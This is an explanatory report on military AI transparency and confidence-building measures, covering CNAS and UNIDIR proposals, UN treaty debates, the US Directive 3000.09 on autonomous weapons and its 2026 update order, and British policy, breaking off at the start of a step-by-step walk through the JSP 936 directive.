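# Transparency and information exchange between armed forces about military AI

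## What military transparency measures are and how they are supposed to work

Military transparency measures are steps by which armed forces tell one another, or the public, what weapons they have, what they are doing with them and what rules they work under. A defence ministry may publish its policy on a class of weapon, announce an exercise weeks ahead, or let foreign officers watch it. These measures are a type of confidence-building measure (CBM), a usually voluntary step by which states lower the risk of misreading each other without limiting their weapons. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 study by Puscas for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), uses the standard UN definition of CBMs as planned procedures to prevent hostilities, avert escalation, ease military tension and build trust between countries.

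Confidence-building measures (CBMs) differ from arms control, in which states agree to give up certain weapons or certain uses of them. The United States and the Soviet Union developed early modern CBMs after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, beginning with a hotline between their leaders in 1963, and the term entered diplomatic language at the Helsinki conference of 1975. Most CBMs are not legally binding, but states come to expect them of each other, and Puscas reports that governments that abruptly dropped a long-standing practice have faced stern political reactions.

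### Five kinds of measure

There is no agreed way to classify CBMs. The UN keeps a repository with five categories, two of which cover training and joint institutions. *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses four categories from the scholar Marie-France Desjardins. Sorting the measures by what a state does makes it easier to see how disclosure works, and gives five kinds.

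- A state can publish information. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, file forms on their laws, their laboratories and their past weapons programmes.
- It can notify others of an event, such as a troop movement, a space launch or a risky satellite manoeuvre, so that nobody has to guess what the event is.
- It can invite observers to an exercise, a launch site or a demonstration of a new weapon.
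- It can keep a communication channel open. Hotlines are the famous case (India and Pakistan have one too), but regular meetings between officers also count.
- It can restrain its own activities. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement barred American and Soviet warships from dangerous manoeuvres around each other, and other agreements cap the number of very large exercises.

Only the first three are transparency measures in the strict sense, because they work by disclosing something. A hotline carries only what the two sides choose to send, and restraint changes what states do rather than what they know about each other. In practice, the different kinds of measures depend on each other. For example, a cap on large exercises is hard to police unless states also announce their exercises.

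It is difficult to show how much these measures achieve, because when a war does not happen, there is little evidence of why. CNAS cites the Chinese-Indian border as a mixed case. The two countries had a series of CBMs there, but their troops still fought in 2020. However, both sides mostly refrained from using firearms, in line with agreements from 1996 and 2005, and CNAS thinks this probably kept the death toll down. This explanation is plausible, and the evidence for CBMs is usually no stronger.

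### The security dilemma and three errors

Suppose a country stations armed drones on its border because it fears a raid from its neighbour. The drones could also be used to attack the neighbour, which cannot tell whether they are for defence or attack. The neighbour therefore buys its own drones, and the first country takes this as confirmation of its fear. Both countries are now less safe, although each wanted only to protect itself. Political scientists call this the security dilemma.

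With AI, the dilemma can affect the quality of weapons as well as their number. CNAS describes a government with a new AI system of uncertain reliability. If the government believes that rivals are rushing similar systems into service, it has a reason to cut its own testing short, and rivals who believe the same about it have the same reason. The result would be a race to the bottom on safety, driven by each side's beliefs about the other's haste. Disclosure might correct those beliefs when they are false.

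Policymakers generally judge a rival by its capabilities and its intentions, and can misjudge either, as CNAS notes, citing Robert Jervis's 1978 article on the security dilemma. A government that overrates a rival's capability will arm against a threat that does not exist, and one that underrates it may start a war it expects to win easily. CNAS suspects that capability will become harder to judge as more of it moves into software, but says that AI tools for gathering and analysing intelligence could instead make everyone's forces easier to assess.

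States misjudge each other's intentions because the same equipment can be used for attack and defence. Published rules on who may use a weapon, and when, can give a rival information about intentions that a photograph of the weapon cannot, but they are easy to fake. Formal theories of signalling address when such statements are credible.

The remaining error is mistaking an accident or an exercise for an attack. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2022), an earlier framing paper for the same UNIDIR project, describes some ways military AI could lead to this error. A navigation fault could send a drone into a neighbour's airspace at a tense moment, or an air-defence system could prompt its crew to fire at an object that is no threat. The other side would then have to decide, perhaps in minutes, whether the act was deliberate.

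Governments have never had perfect control over their soldiers, so the question of whether an attack was intended is not new, but autonomy complicates it. CNAS asks whether a country whose troops are fired on by an autonomous system should read the shots as a deliberate signal from the other side's leaders or as a malfunction. The system might also have worked exactly as its programmers intended in a situation they had not foreseen, so that no human chose the result. And a drone that has lost its radio link cannot receive an order to stop, so it might go on fighting after its government had agreed to a ceasefire, which the other side would see as a broken promise.

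### The weapons and the vocabulary

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. The definition is based on what the weapon does, so a system that follows simple fixed rules can qualify without containing any AI in the modern sense.

A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or courses of action to people, who make the decision. The Maven Smart System, which US forces used to help identify targets in Iran during the airstrikes of February to April 2026, fits this definition. But usage varies, and *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) classifies Maven as automatic targeting and reserves "decision support" for software that recommends courses of action to commanders. A state that promised openness about one category could withhold a lot of information by classifying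 its systems under the other.

Doctrine means the official principles by which an armed force plans and fights. It would cover, for instance, whether a unit may send out a drone that keeps searching for targets after losing contact. A directive is a binding internal order from a defence ministry, and is narrower and firmer than doctrine.

A weapons review is a state's legal check of whether a new weapon could be used lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties to conduct one. The lawyers who carry it out need to know how the weapon behaves, so they depend on test and evaluation, the trials and analysis by which a military decides whether a system performs as required and fails safely. A system that learned its behaviour from data can perform well in trials and badly in conditions that its training did not cover, so the value of the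 trials depends heavily on the range of conditions they include.

### Why AI strains methods built for tanks

Tanks are well suited to disclosure because satellites can photograph them, inspectors can walk around them, and a country cannot double its stock in a week. The number of tanks a country reports each year therefore means roughly the same thing to the country reporting it and the countries reading it, and it stays accurate for a while.

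Two drones from the same production line may look identical even if one waits for an operator's command before it fires and the other picks its own targets. A software update could turn the first into the second overnight. Inspectors could count both correctly and still not learn whether either one picks its own targets, which is what worries their government. CNAS calls this a major hurdle for checking compliance with any arms control agreement, since outsiders cannot readily observe or inspect the programming.

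CNAS gives the example of a fighter pilot who tips a wing to show an opponent the missiles underneath. The opponent believes the signal because the missiles are visible. A military could paint its autonomous vehicles a certain colour or have them broadcast a radio signal, but nothing guarantees that the colour or signal matches what the software does. Even honest markings could mislead, because "levels of autonomy" is an unclear concept for a machine with several modes. Foreign observers would also be less able to understand a system than its own operators, who CNAS points out have sometimes misunderstood their systems' functions and caused accidents.

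Scope is a further difficulty, because AI is a general-purpose technology, more like the computer than the missile, and is widely used in civilian life. The UN Secretary-General's advisory board on disarmament concludes in its interim findings that traditional arms control approaches may be insufficient, and it wants measures that treat AI as part of a larger system of people and machines (United Nations, *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters*, 2026). Definitions are also missing, but states may not need them to agree on measures. Participants at a UNIDIR workshop in May 2024 observed that states agreed on CBMs for outer space without ever defining a space weapon.

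A military can keep an AI weapon's code secret and still disclose the policy, legal review and testing behind it. Others can also observe how the weapon behaves. CNAS argues, for example, that other navies can see whether an autonomous boat keeps its distance, even though outsiders cannot read its program. Most of the measures that researchers have proposed for military AI focus on either the process around a weapon or its conduct.

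### What CNAS and UNIDIR proposed

The CNAS paper of January 2021, the early statement of the field, sets out thirteen possible measures as ideas for study rather than recommendations, and gives drawbacks for most of them. UNIDIR first addressed the subject in its 2022 framing paper. It then published a survey of the risks, *AI and International Security* (Puscas 2023), and a 2024 study that lists ten suggestions. UNIDIR's scope is wider than military uses, so some of its suggestions concern civilian research or national strategies in general. The table sorts the main proposals into the five kinds.

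| Kind | CNAS, 2021 | Puscas, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing information | Principles for military AI; public statements on the importance of testing; descriptions of test and evaluation processes | National AI strategies; outlines of how a state conducts weapons reviews; good practice and lessons from testing |
| Notifying events | Information about autonomous systems bound for disputed areas; markings that show a system's degree of autonomy | No separate item; an incident-reporting mechanism appears as an example |
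| Inviting observers | None | None |
| Keeping channels | Talks between militaries; talks between academics; a possible hotline for incidents | Talks between militaries on doctrine and rules of engagement; exchanges between technical experts; a new UN expert group on CBMs for AI |
| Restraining activities | A code of conduct; rules for encounters between autonomous systems; areas closed to them; human control of every nuclear launch decision; no nuclear weapons on uncrewed submarines or aircraft | A code of conduct for autonomous weapons; joint declarations against using AI in certain high-risk settings |

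Some proposals fit none of the rows because they are about cooperation. The CNAS and Puscas lists both include civilian research on AI safety. CNAS also lists international test standards, and Puscas lists paid training for the experts who review weapons.

It is odd that neither list includes a measure for observers, since observers were part of the first European confidence-building measures and the UN repository includes invitations to watch demonstrations of new weapons. The reason may be that an observer at a test range could not inspect the code. But if outsiders can judge conduct, watching a system operate should have some value.

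The most developed proposal is an "international autonomous incidents agreement", which CNAS models on the naval agreement of 1972. States would agree how their uncrewed ships and aircraft should behave when they meet, tell each other about deployments in disputed areas and consult when something goes wrong. Without an agreement, a state could still announce a rule, for example that its autonomous vessels will fire only if fired upon. If every state adopted that rule, no autonomous system would shoot first. The weakness is that states have an incentive to break such rules. Before the First World War, submarines came under old rules on stopping merchant ships, but these rules later collapsed because submarines could follow them only by surfacing and exposing themselves to attack.

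A state that explains how it tests military AI helps others avoid accidents, but it also helps adversaries field weapons that work. CNAS suggests describing the bureaucratic process and withholding the technical detail, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Each government would have to judge whether a rival's unreliable weapons are more dangerous than its reliable ones. Publishing principles carries a different risk, because a state that plainly acts against them damages its own credibility and perhaps the norm as well. Talks between militaries are hardest to arrange when trust is lowest, which is when they would help most.

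These ideas have developed little. The toolbox that the United Nations board outlined in July 2026 consists of information-sharing, common standards for testing and evaluation, structured dialogues and help for states with less technical capacity. CNAS or UNIDIR had already proposed each of these in some form. The board was still asking whether such measures should address safety, security or both, and to whom they should apply.

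### With a treaty or without one

Governments that otherwise disagree about autonomous weapons have mostly spoken well of confidence-building measures (CBMs), but they differ over what the measures are for. They have argued about this mainly in the Group of Governmental Experts that discusses autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

Puscas traces the positions through papers and statements from 2022 and 2023. Pakistan held that transparency and confidence-building measures (CBMs) take their meaning from legally binding rules, which they complement but cannot replace. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc mainly of developing countries, also insisted that CBMs must not substitute for a treaty, as did a group of ten states that included Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines. Russia wrote about the role of CBMs in regional and global security without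 linking them to a treaty. Türkiye wanted CBMs to come first, to create better conditions for later steps. The United Kingdom argued that a binding instrument could not meet the need for risk reduction by itself, and added that CBMs did not rule out a treaty and would still be needed to implement one.

The British and Pakistani positions are compatible in principle, since both allow for a treaty with CBMs attached. They differ over which should come first and how that affects bargaining power. A state that wants a ban has reason to fear that reluctant powers will point to voluntary measures while they go on building weapons. Puscas suggests that some governments may hold back from a code of conduct, even if they think it useful, because promoting it could weaken their case for binding rules. The argument for starting with voluntary measures is that a treaty takes years, while a drone could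 stray across a border next month.

The disagreement had not narrowed by 2026. At a UN meeting on military AI in June, which the United States did not attend, the options ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information, and Klare reports that Russia adamantly opposed anything binding. The CCW's review conference followed in November. By the middle of that week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a notice from Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for one. But the CCW decides by consensus, and *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a report from a newsletter sympathetic to the treaty side, describes how Russia refused the word "negotiate" until the parties settled on a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without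 specifying whether it would be legally binding.

Pakistan and its allies feared voluntary measures with no law behind them, and they can fairly say that this has happened. But they will not exchange information about their military AI until a binding text exists, and they may wait a long time for one, because any party to the CCW can now delay it indefinitely.

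## The published US directive on autonomy in weapons

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its rules for autonomous weapons, in November 2012, more than a year before the first international talks on the subject under the CCW, and replaced it with a longer version in January 2023. The current text, the department's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is 24 pages long and marked as cleared for public release. It is more informative than a speech or a list of principles because it binds the department's own staff, so foreign readers see the same instructions as American programme managers.

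### Three classes of weapon

The directive classifies weapons by who picks the target. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and rank possible targets, time its shot and steer itself in the last seconds, but an operator must decide which targets to attack. A "fire and forget" missile, which nobody controls after launch, also counts as semi-autonomous if its crew uses it in a way that makes it likely that its seeker will find only the target they chose.

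An autonomous weapon picks its own targets once activated. An operator-supervised weapon is a type of autonomous weapon that a person can stop before the damage becomes unacceptable.

The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, instead of a single target. A tank model does not count as such a group. Without this limit, an operator could claim to have selected every enemy tank in a province and call the weapon semi-autonomous.

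The limit still leaves some cases unclear. A July 2026 Just Security analysis, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation seen twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether those targets still count as selected by a person.

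Classification also depends on how the military intends to use the weapon. The Altius, a drone made by the American arms company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but its operators make the final decision on each attack. Just Security therefore describes it as a potentially autonomous weapon used as a semi-autonomous one.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's best-known requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". A 2018 US government paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), calls it a flexible term because the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

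People can exercise judgment in this sense well before the weapon fires. The Congressional Research Service explains that it means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control. A commander who knows how a weapon behaves and sends it into an area where only enemy vehicles are moving has exercised judgment, even without choosing which vehicles it hits.

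There is a reasonable case for leaving the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" open, because a ship's crew under missile attack has seconds to act, while a drone searching for artillery may have hours, and one fixed rule would suit neither. But the open wording also means that outsiders cannot tell what would violate the directive, or whether the United States has violated it.

The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human "in the loop", meaning a person who approves each target. The phrase "in the loop" does not appear in it. Many people believe otherwise, and the Congressional Research Service corrects both errors and blames news reports for them. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to a report in the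 trade publication Breaking Defense on the day the revision was released.

Officials as well as journalists have caused confusion about the directive. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told the news site NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). This is wrong, since the directive sets out how to get approval for weapons with no such operator. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told senators that spring that "AI is not making lethal decisions" (NBC Palm Springs, 2026). This could be true of current practice, but the directive does not guarantee it. A foreign government therefore has to decide whether to believe the directive's text or what officials say about it.

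### The senior review

The directive works mainly through a special review for autonomous weapons, on top of the usual checks. Three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development, the move from early design to full engineering. Three must also approve it before fielding, when troops receive it for real operations. The policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer, take part both times.

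| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Third official | Under secretary for research and engineering | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment |
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Training, controls and doctrine have demonstrated it |
| Limits of time and place | The weapon is designed to finish within them, or else to stop or ask an operator | No separate item |
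| Risk to people and things that are not targets | The design and the planned use take account of it | No separate item |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests cover realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |
| Later changes | No separate item | A monitoring system is in place |

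Four kinds of weapon skip this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against attacks that are very fast or very numerous
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, for example to disable a vehicle's electronics

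The last three exemptions apply only if the weapon selects "materiel" targets (equipment). Any weapon that selects people as targets on its own needs the review.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", a phrase the directive does not define. The waiver clause covers the review and its criteria but does not mention the directive's separate rules on testing and legal checks, so these should still apply to a weapon with a waiver.

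### One weapon on the flowchart

Suppose the US Army wants a drone that flies behind enemy lines, circles for up to two hours over an area that an officer has marked on a map, listens for air-defence radars and dives onto any it finds. The enemy will probably jam its radio link, so it has to work without one. Israel's Harpy drone has hunted radars this way since the early 1990s. According to Just Security, it is arguably autonomous by the Pentagon's definition.

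The directive includes a one-page flowchart for such cases. Four of its five questions determine whether a weapon needs the review, and a "yes" to any of them exempts the weapon.

The chart's first question is whether the weapon is only semi-autonomous, or close enough to something already approved. The drone is autonomous because the officer chooses only an area and a type of target, and the drone then chooses which radars to attack. It is also new, so no earlier approval covers it. The next two questions are about operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed or uncrewed platforms, but this drone is used to attack. The fourth is whether the weapon uses only non-lethal force, but the drone carries a warhead. All four answers are "no", so the drone goes to review. The fifth question, which comes after the review, is whether the officials approved the drone. If they did not, the Army may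 not develop or field it.

At the first review, the designers would have to explain how the drone distinguishes a battery's radar from the one at a civilian airport, and what happens after two hours. The directive requires a weapon that cannot finish within its limits to stop or get new input from an operator. With its radio jammed, this drone could only stop. Before fielding the drone, the Army would need trained crews, a finished legal review, and test results from realistic conditions, including decoys the enemy might use.

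Small changes to the drone or its use would change which reviews it needs. If an operator had to confirm every radar, it would be semi-autonomous and need no senior review. If its job were to shoot down drones attacking an uncrewed truck on operations, and a person could stop it, it would be exempt. If an approved version received new software to attack ships as well, it would probably need both reviews again, because the directive requires this when the set of targets changes substantially. It would need no review while the Army was only experimenting with it. Horowitz confirmed in 2023 that the directive's review does not cover the science and technology phase, which, according to Breaking Defense, included the most advanced autonomous weapons programmes at the time.

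### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The 2012 version had 15 pages. The 2023 revision added the flowchart, the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, duties for offices created after 2012, and a permanent working group to help officials prepare reviews. The requirement for two approvals did not change. Paul Scharre, who co-wrote the CNAS paper on confidence-building measures, told Breaking Defense that the old text required a review without explaining how to get one.

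The revision also widened the exemptions. The 2012 text already allowed a defensive system such as the Patriot, an air-defence missile, to fire in automatic mode without a senior review. Scharre pointed out that the 2023 text extends this exemption to systems located away from the installation they defend. Breaking Defense adds that such a weapon could go on firing after its remote supervisor lost contact with it. This could save a base from a missile attack that began with jamming, but it could also lead to mistaken firings like those by Patriot batteries in 2003.

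The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was new. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, thought that its scope depended heavily on the meaning of "defending". By his reading, a robot dog carrying supplies could have an autonomous cannon without senior approval, and could use it if the dog wandered near enemy tanks, so long as it did not target humans, although tanks usually have humans inside.

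The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, as quoted at the time by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), referred to intervention by "a human operator". The 2023 definition says only "an operator", but the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person. Because the whole document is public, a reader who suspects the Pentagon of making room for software to do the supervising can quickly check the glossary.

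Horowitz said that the Department of Defense must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, and that bureaucratic timelines drove the release of the new version. He also told Breaking Defense that the department wanted "a common understanding both inside and outside the Pentagon" of what the directive says. The department's press release, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, presented the update as a sign of commitment to being a "transparent global leader".

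Outside experts mostly saw the directive as helping weapons developers. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association expected it to signal to commanders and project managers that they could go ahead, since they would now know which criteria they had to meet. Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots said that it was "not a policy of self-restraint". Both judgments fit the text. The directive is mainly a set of instructions for getting autonomous weapons approved. Its value to other countries is a side effect, though officials knew about it and wanted it.

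### What a foreign analyst can learn from it

Foreign readers can learn from the directive how the approval process is supposed to work, including which officials sign, which office receives the requests and which changes to a weapon require fresh approval. The testing requirements also show what the Pentagon worries about. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour that emerges when a system runs, check that engineers can quickly reprogram an AI weapon with new data, and test again after software changes to make sure that safety features still work.

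The glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. This does not mean reducing risk to the lowest possible level, which a weapon could reach only by never firing.

If an American drone crossed a border during a crisis and then turned back, an analyst who knew the directive would have some reason to think that it had reached its limits and was designed to do so. This would be weak evidence, because the analyst would not know whether that drone had passed a review, been exempt from one or received a waiver.

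The Pentagon has not disclosed this information, and became less open about it as the subject became more pressing. In March 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Breaking Defense noted that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for a review or any that did had received a waiver. After the 2023 revision, officials stopped answering questions about reviews. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that spokespeople, questioned over several months, said they could not comment on any particular weapon. They would not say why, or whether this was official policy. One senior expert said that the department had started the process and that the details were "not unclassified".

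It seems likely from the change that at least one weapon has entered the review, since officials were willing to say "none" in 2019, but they may simply have adopted a stricter rule about comments. In 2026 it was still unclear whether the United States had authorised offensive, fully autonomous weapons for use. Just Security found no reports that it had, and no direct statement from the Pentagon that it had not.

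The directive also does not apply to cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or anything that is not a weapon system. The last exclusion matters most, because much of the AI that militaries now use is software that helps people choose targets. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that officials still read the definition as if it were about the drone or missile, while the decision to strike is moving into software that combines sensor data and assigns targets to many weapons at once. CSIS wants the definition to cover that software too. Until it does, little in the directive will apply to the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon made a formal programme in March 2026.

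### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security. It gave the secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update to Directive 3000.09, and it requires the department to review the directive every year after that. CSIS notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle.

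The memorandum gives mixed guidance on what the update should contain. It criticizes earlier administrations for slowing the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy" and orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, which could justify shortening the senior review in a new directive. It also demands rigorous testing and reliable, controllable AI systems, and keeps commanders accountable, which could justify keeping the review.

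In early December 2026, three months after the deadline, there was no public sign of a new version. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued a new text without publishing it. The memorandum does not order the Pentagon to publish the directive, and it provides for a separate classified annex on sensitive matters. Foreign governments have a 2023 text that the president has told the Pentagon to replace, and they cannot be sure it is still in force.

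Yearly reviews could make the directive more useful as a disclosure, since readers would have a recent text and could follow the changes from year to year. They could also make it less useful, because a rival can base few plans on a rule that may change every summer, and a department that revises its rules so often may see less point in publishing each version.

The order worried some people who had no objection to the existing directive. In a letter to Hegseth a week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned that hasty changes could lead to friendly fire or the deaths of civilians in countries that host American troops. An adversary might tamper with a poorly tested weapon to cause such an incident, so that the host government would expel US forces. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had briefed allies on autonomous weapons stationed in or passing through their territory,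 and how often. His question suggests that any such briefings are not well known, even in Congress. He had received no answer when NOTUS reported on the letter the following week.

Horowitz, who had left government by then, was less worried about the update and told NOTUS that the military could be trusted to want reliable weapons, but saw a chance for Congress to put the human role in decisions about force into law.

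### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

Congress requires the Pentagon to tell it much of what the department will not tell the public. The Congressional Research Service lists three such duties, imposed by successive annual defence acts. The secretary must notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and give reasons. Every year until the end of 2029, the department must tell the committees which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Under the act for fiscal year 2026, it must also tell Congress about any waiver of the review.

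If the Pentagon follows these laws, some members of Congress know which weapons have passed. They should also know whether a new directive exists, since a version issued by the September deadline was due to the committees by early October. Foreign governments learn only what the committees or the press make public, but they do know that the department must account to someone outside it, which they could not learn from the directive alone.

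In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went further with a draft of the next annual defence act that would write the 2023 review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Systems would have to let operators supervise and stop them, and would have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The Pentagon would set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would also forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch. According to NOTUS, the draft would make the Pentagon report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its safety testing.

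The draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology and does not try to stop these weapons. The Republican majority accepted language that came largely from Democrats. The draft also gives much of the work of checking the weapons to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

Writing the directive into law would matter to other countries mainly because the rules would be harder to change. A secretary can rewrite a directive, in secret if necessary, but only Congress can change a statute, and it does so in public. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to write the 2023 policy into law in the same month that the president ordered the Pentagon to revise it.

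### A new command for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon has been much more open about its ambitions for autonomous weapons than about its reviews of them. In April 2026 General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that autonomous weapons would be a "key and essential part" of American warfare (Defense One, *Autonomous weapons will be 'key part' of US warfare*, 2026). On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*, 2026), equal in rank to the headquarters that run American operations around the world.

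A four-star officer would lead the Autonomous Warfare Command, with powers to buy equipment that the armed services normally hold themselves. Hegseth wants to combine procurement with operations so that engineers can change drones quickly in response to what troops learn (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command. According to a one-page memo of 30 November obtained by the website DefenseScoop, the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working at a basic level by 1 October (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon wants legislation from Congress, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if none comes.

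It is unclear how the command would fit into the 2023 directive. The directive applies to every part of the department, so the new headquarters would have to follow it. But it assumes that the services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies develop weapons and submit them for review, while combatant commands use them as approved. A command that did both would presumably have to submit its own weapons. The directive also singles out fast changes to software and targets as possible grounds for a new review. If the command is to adapt its drones every few weeks, either the reviews must become much faster or the rules on when they apply must loosen. The mission statement quoted from the memo mentions speed, scale and cost, but not review.

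### The targeting doctrine that leaked

On 25 June 2026 Bloomberg reported, based on internal documents, that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine, the principles by which military staffs choose what to strike. According to *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a blog post by the software company SoftwareSeni, the Pentagon had approved the revision in April but had neither announced nor released it.

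Targeting doctrine covers much of what Directive 3000.09 leaves out. The directive regulates weapons, while the doctrine governs the human process before a weapon is fired, where software like Maven proposes targets. The United States has therefore published its rules for a kind of weapon it has never confirmed having, but withheld its latest rules for using AI in targeting, which it has already done in a war.

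Russian state media covered the report within a day. Sputnik's Chinese-language article *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) has a headline saying that the Pentagon "allows" AI a greater role in choosing future targets. The article itself is fairly careful. It says that humans start actions under current rules, but that the doctrine foresees a possible move to systems in which AI starts them under human control. It adds that the speed of future wars and rivals' progress may force the US military to use fully autonomous systems. It also quotes an American official's assurance that the AI in use does not automatically select or attack targets. It ends with the use of Maven in planning the strikes on Iran, and wrongly calls Maven a flight-control platform.

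Life.ru reported more bluntly, under the headline *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), that the Pentagon "will entrust" AI with choosing targets in future wars. American planners had written this down only as a possibility, and in its summary Life.ru makes the milder claim that AI will have a more important role. Life.ru names Bloomberg as its source and acknowledges financial support from a Russian ministry.

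Sources outside Russia did this too. The SoftwareSeni post presents a possible future as the current rule when it states that the doctrine moves humans from starting strikes to monitoring strikes that AI starts. The Russian agency was more accurate on this point than the post. Each side's public was hearing that the other side was about to hand its weapons over to machines. On 24 June, the day before Bloomberg's report, Schogol, writing for the military news site Task & Purpose, quoted a retired American general who said that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran were the ones trying to replace humans with AI.

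The Joint Staff replied that the revision came from years of study and drew on lessons from a range of situations, but it did not say what the doctrine allows. A Chinese officer who reads that Directive 3000.09 bans autonomous weapons can look up the text and find that it does not, but has no way to check what Sputnik wrote about the unpublished doctrine. Publishing the doctrine would not have prevented misleading headlines, as the long history of errors about the directive shows.

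## What Britain, China and Russia have published about military AI

Britain, China and Russia have all published texts on military AI, but for different readers. Britain's include binding instructions to its own defence staff. China's and Russia's are mostly papers for the CCW expert group, in which diplomats propose what all states should do. Foreign analysts can use the British instructions to predict what officers will do, whereas the diplomatic papers mainly show what China and Russia would like other states to accept.

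The texts are easier to compare on five points: whether each text binds the armed forces, defines autonomous weapons, describes how a weapon gets approved, describes testing, and discloses anything about systems in service.

### Britain's denial

The UK Ministry of Defence set out Britain's policy in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (June 2022). An annex states that Britain "does not possess fully autonomous weapon systems and has no intention of developing them". Just Security could not find a direct statement from the Pentagon about whether the United States has such weapons.

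The ministry uses "fully autonomous" to mean weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Setting a weapon's limits beforehand can be enough involvement, as it can under the American directive. The ministry's example is a ship's defences against hypersonic missiles, which may have to fire before a person could react. Britain could therefore own such a system and still truthfully tell other countries that it has no fully autonomous weapons.

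*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that a Swedish drone chose and bombed a target by itself, using a map that a person had drawn. The drone would probably count as autonomous under Directive 3000.09 because it picked the target, but under the British policy, drawing the map might be enough human involvement to keep it out of the forbidden class. Britain's denial therefore does not rule out British weapons that pick their own targets.

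The policy of Britain's Ministry of Defence rules out a weapon that nobody has limited or supervised, but the ministry decides case by case how much human involvement is needed. This makes the wording as open as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". The campaign group Drone Wars UK told Computer Weekly that the ministry's claims about AI weapons were "vague to the point of meaninglessness", which goes too far given that exclusion.

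### JSP 936, step by step

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive known as JSP 936, turns the policy into instructions. It applies to all the ministry's staff at every stage from early research to the scrapping of equipment. It uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for good practice. The directive covers much that the American one leaves out, including decision-support software and language models for personnel work. It excludes search engines, predictive text on phones and low-risk office tools.

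Suppose the Royal Navy wants software that lets an uncrewed boat recognise and attack small, fast craft. The project would go roughly like this:

1. The team identifies its Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees the responsible use of AI in that part of defence, and takes legal advice.
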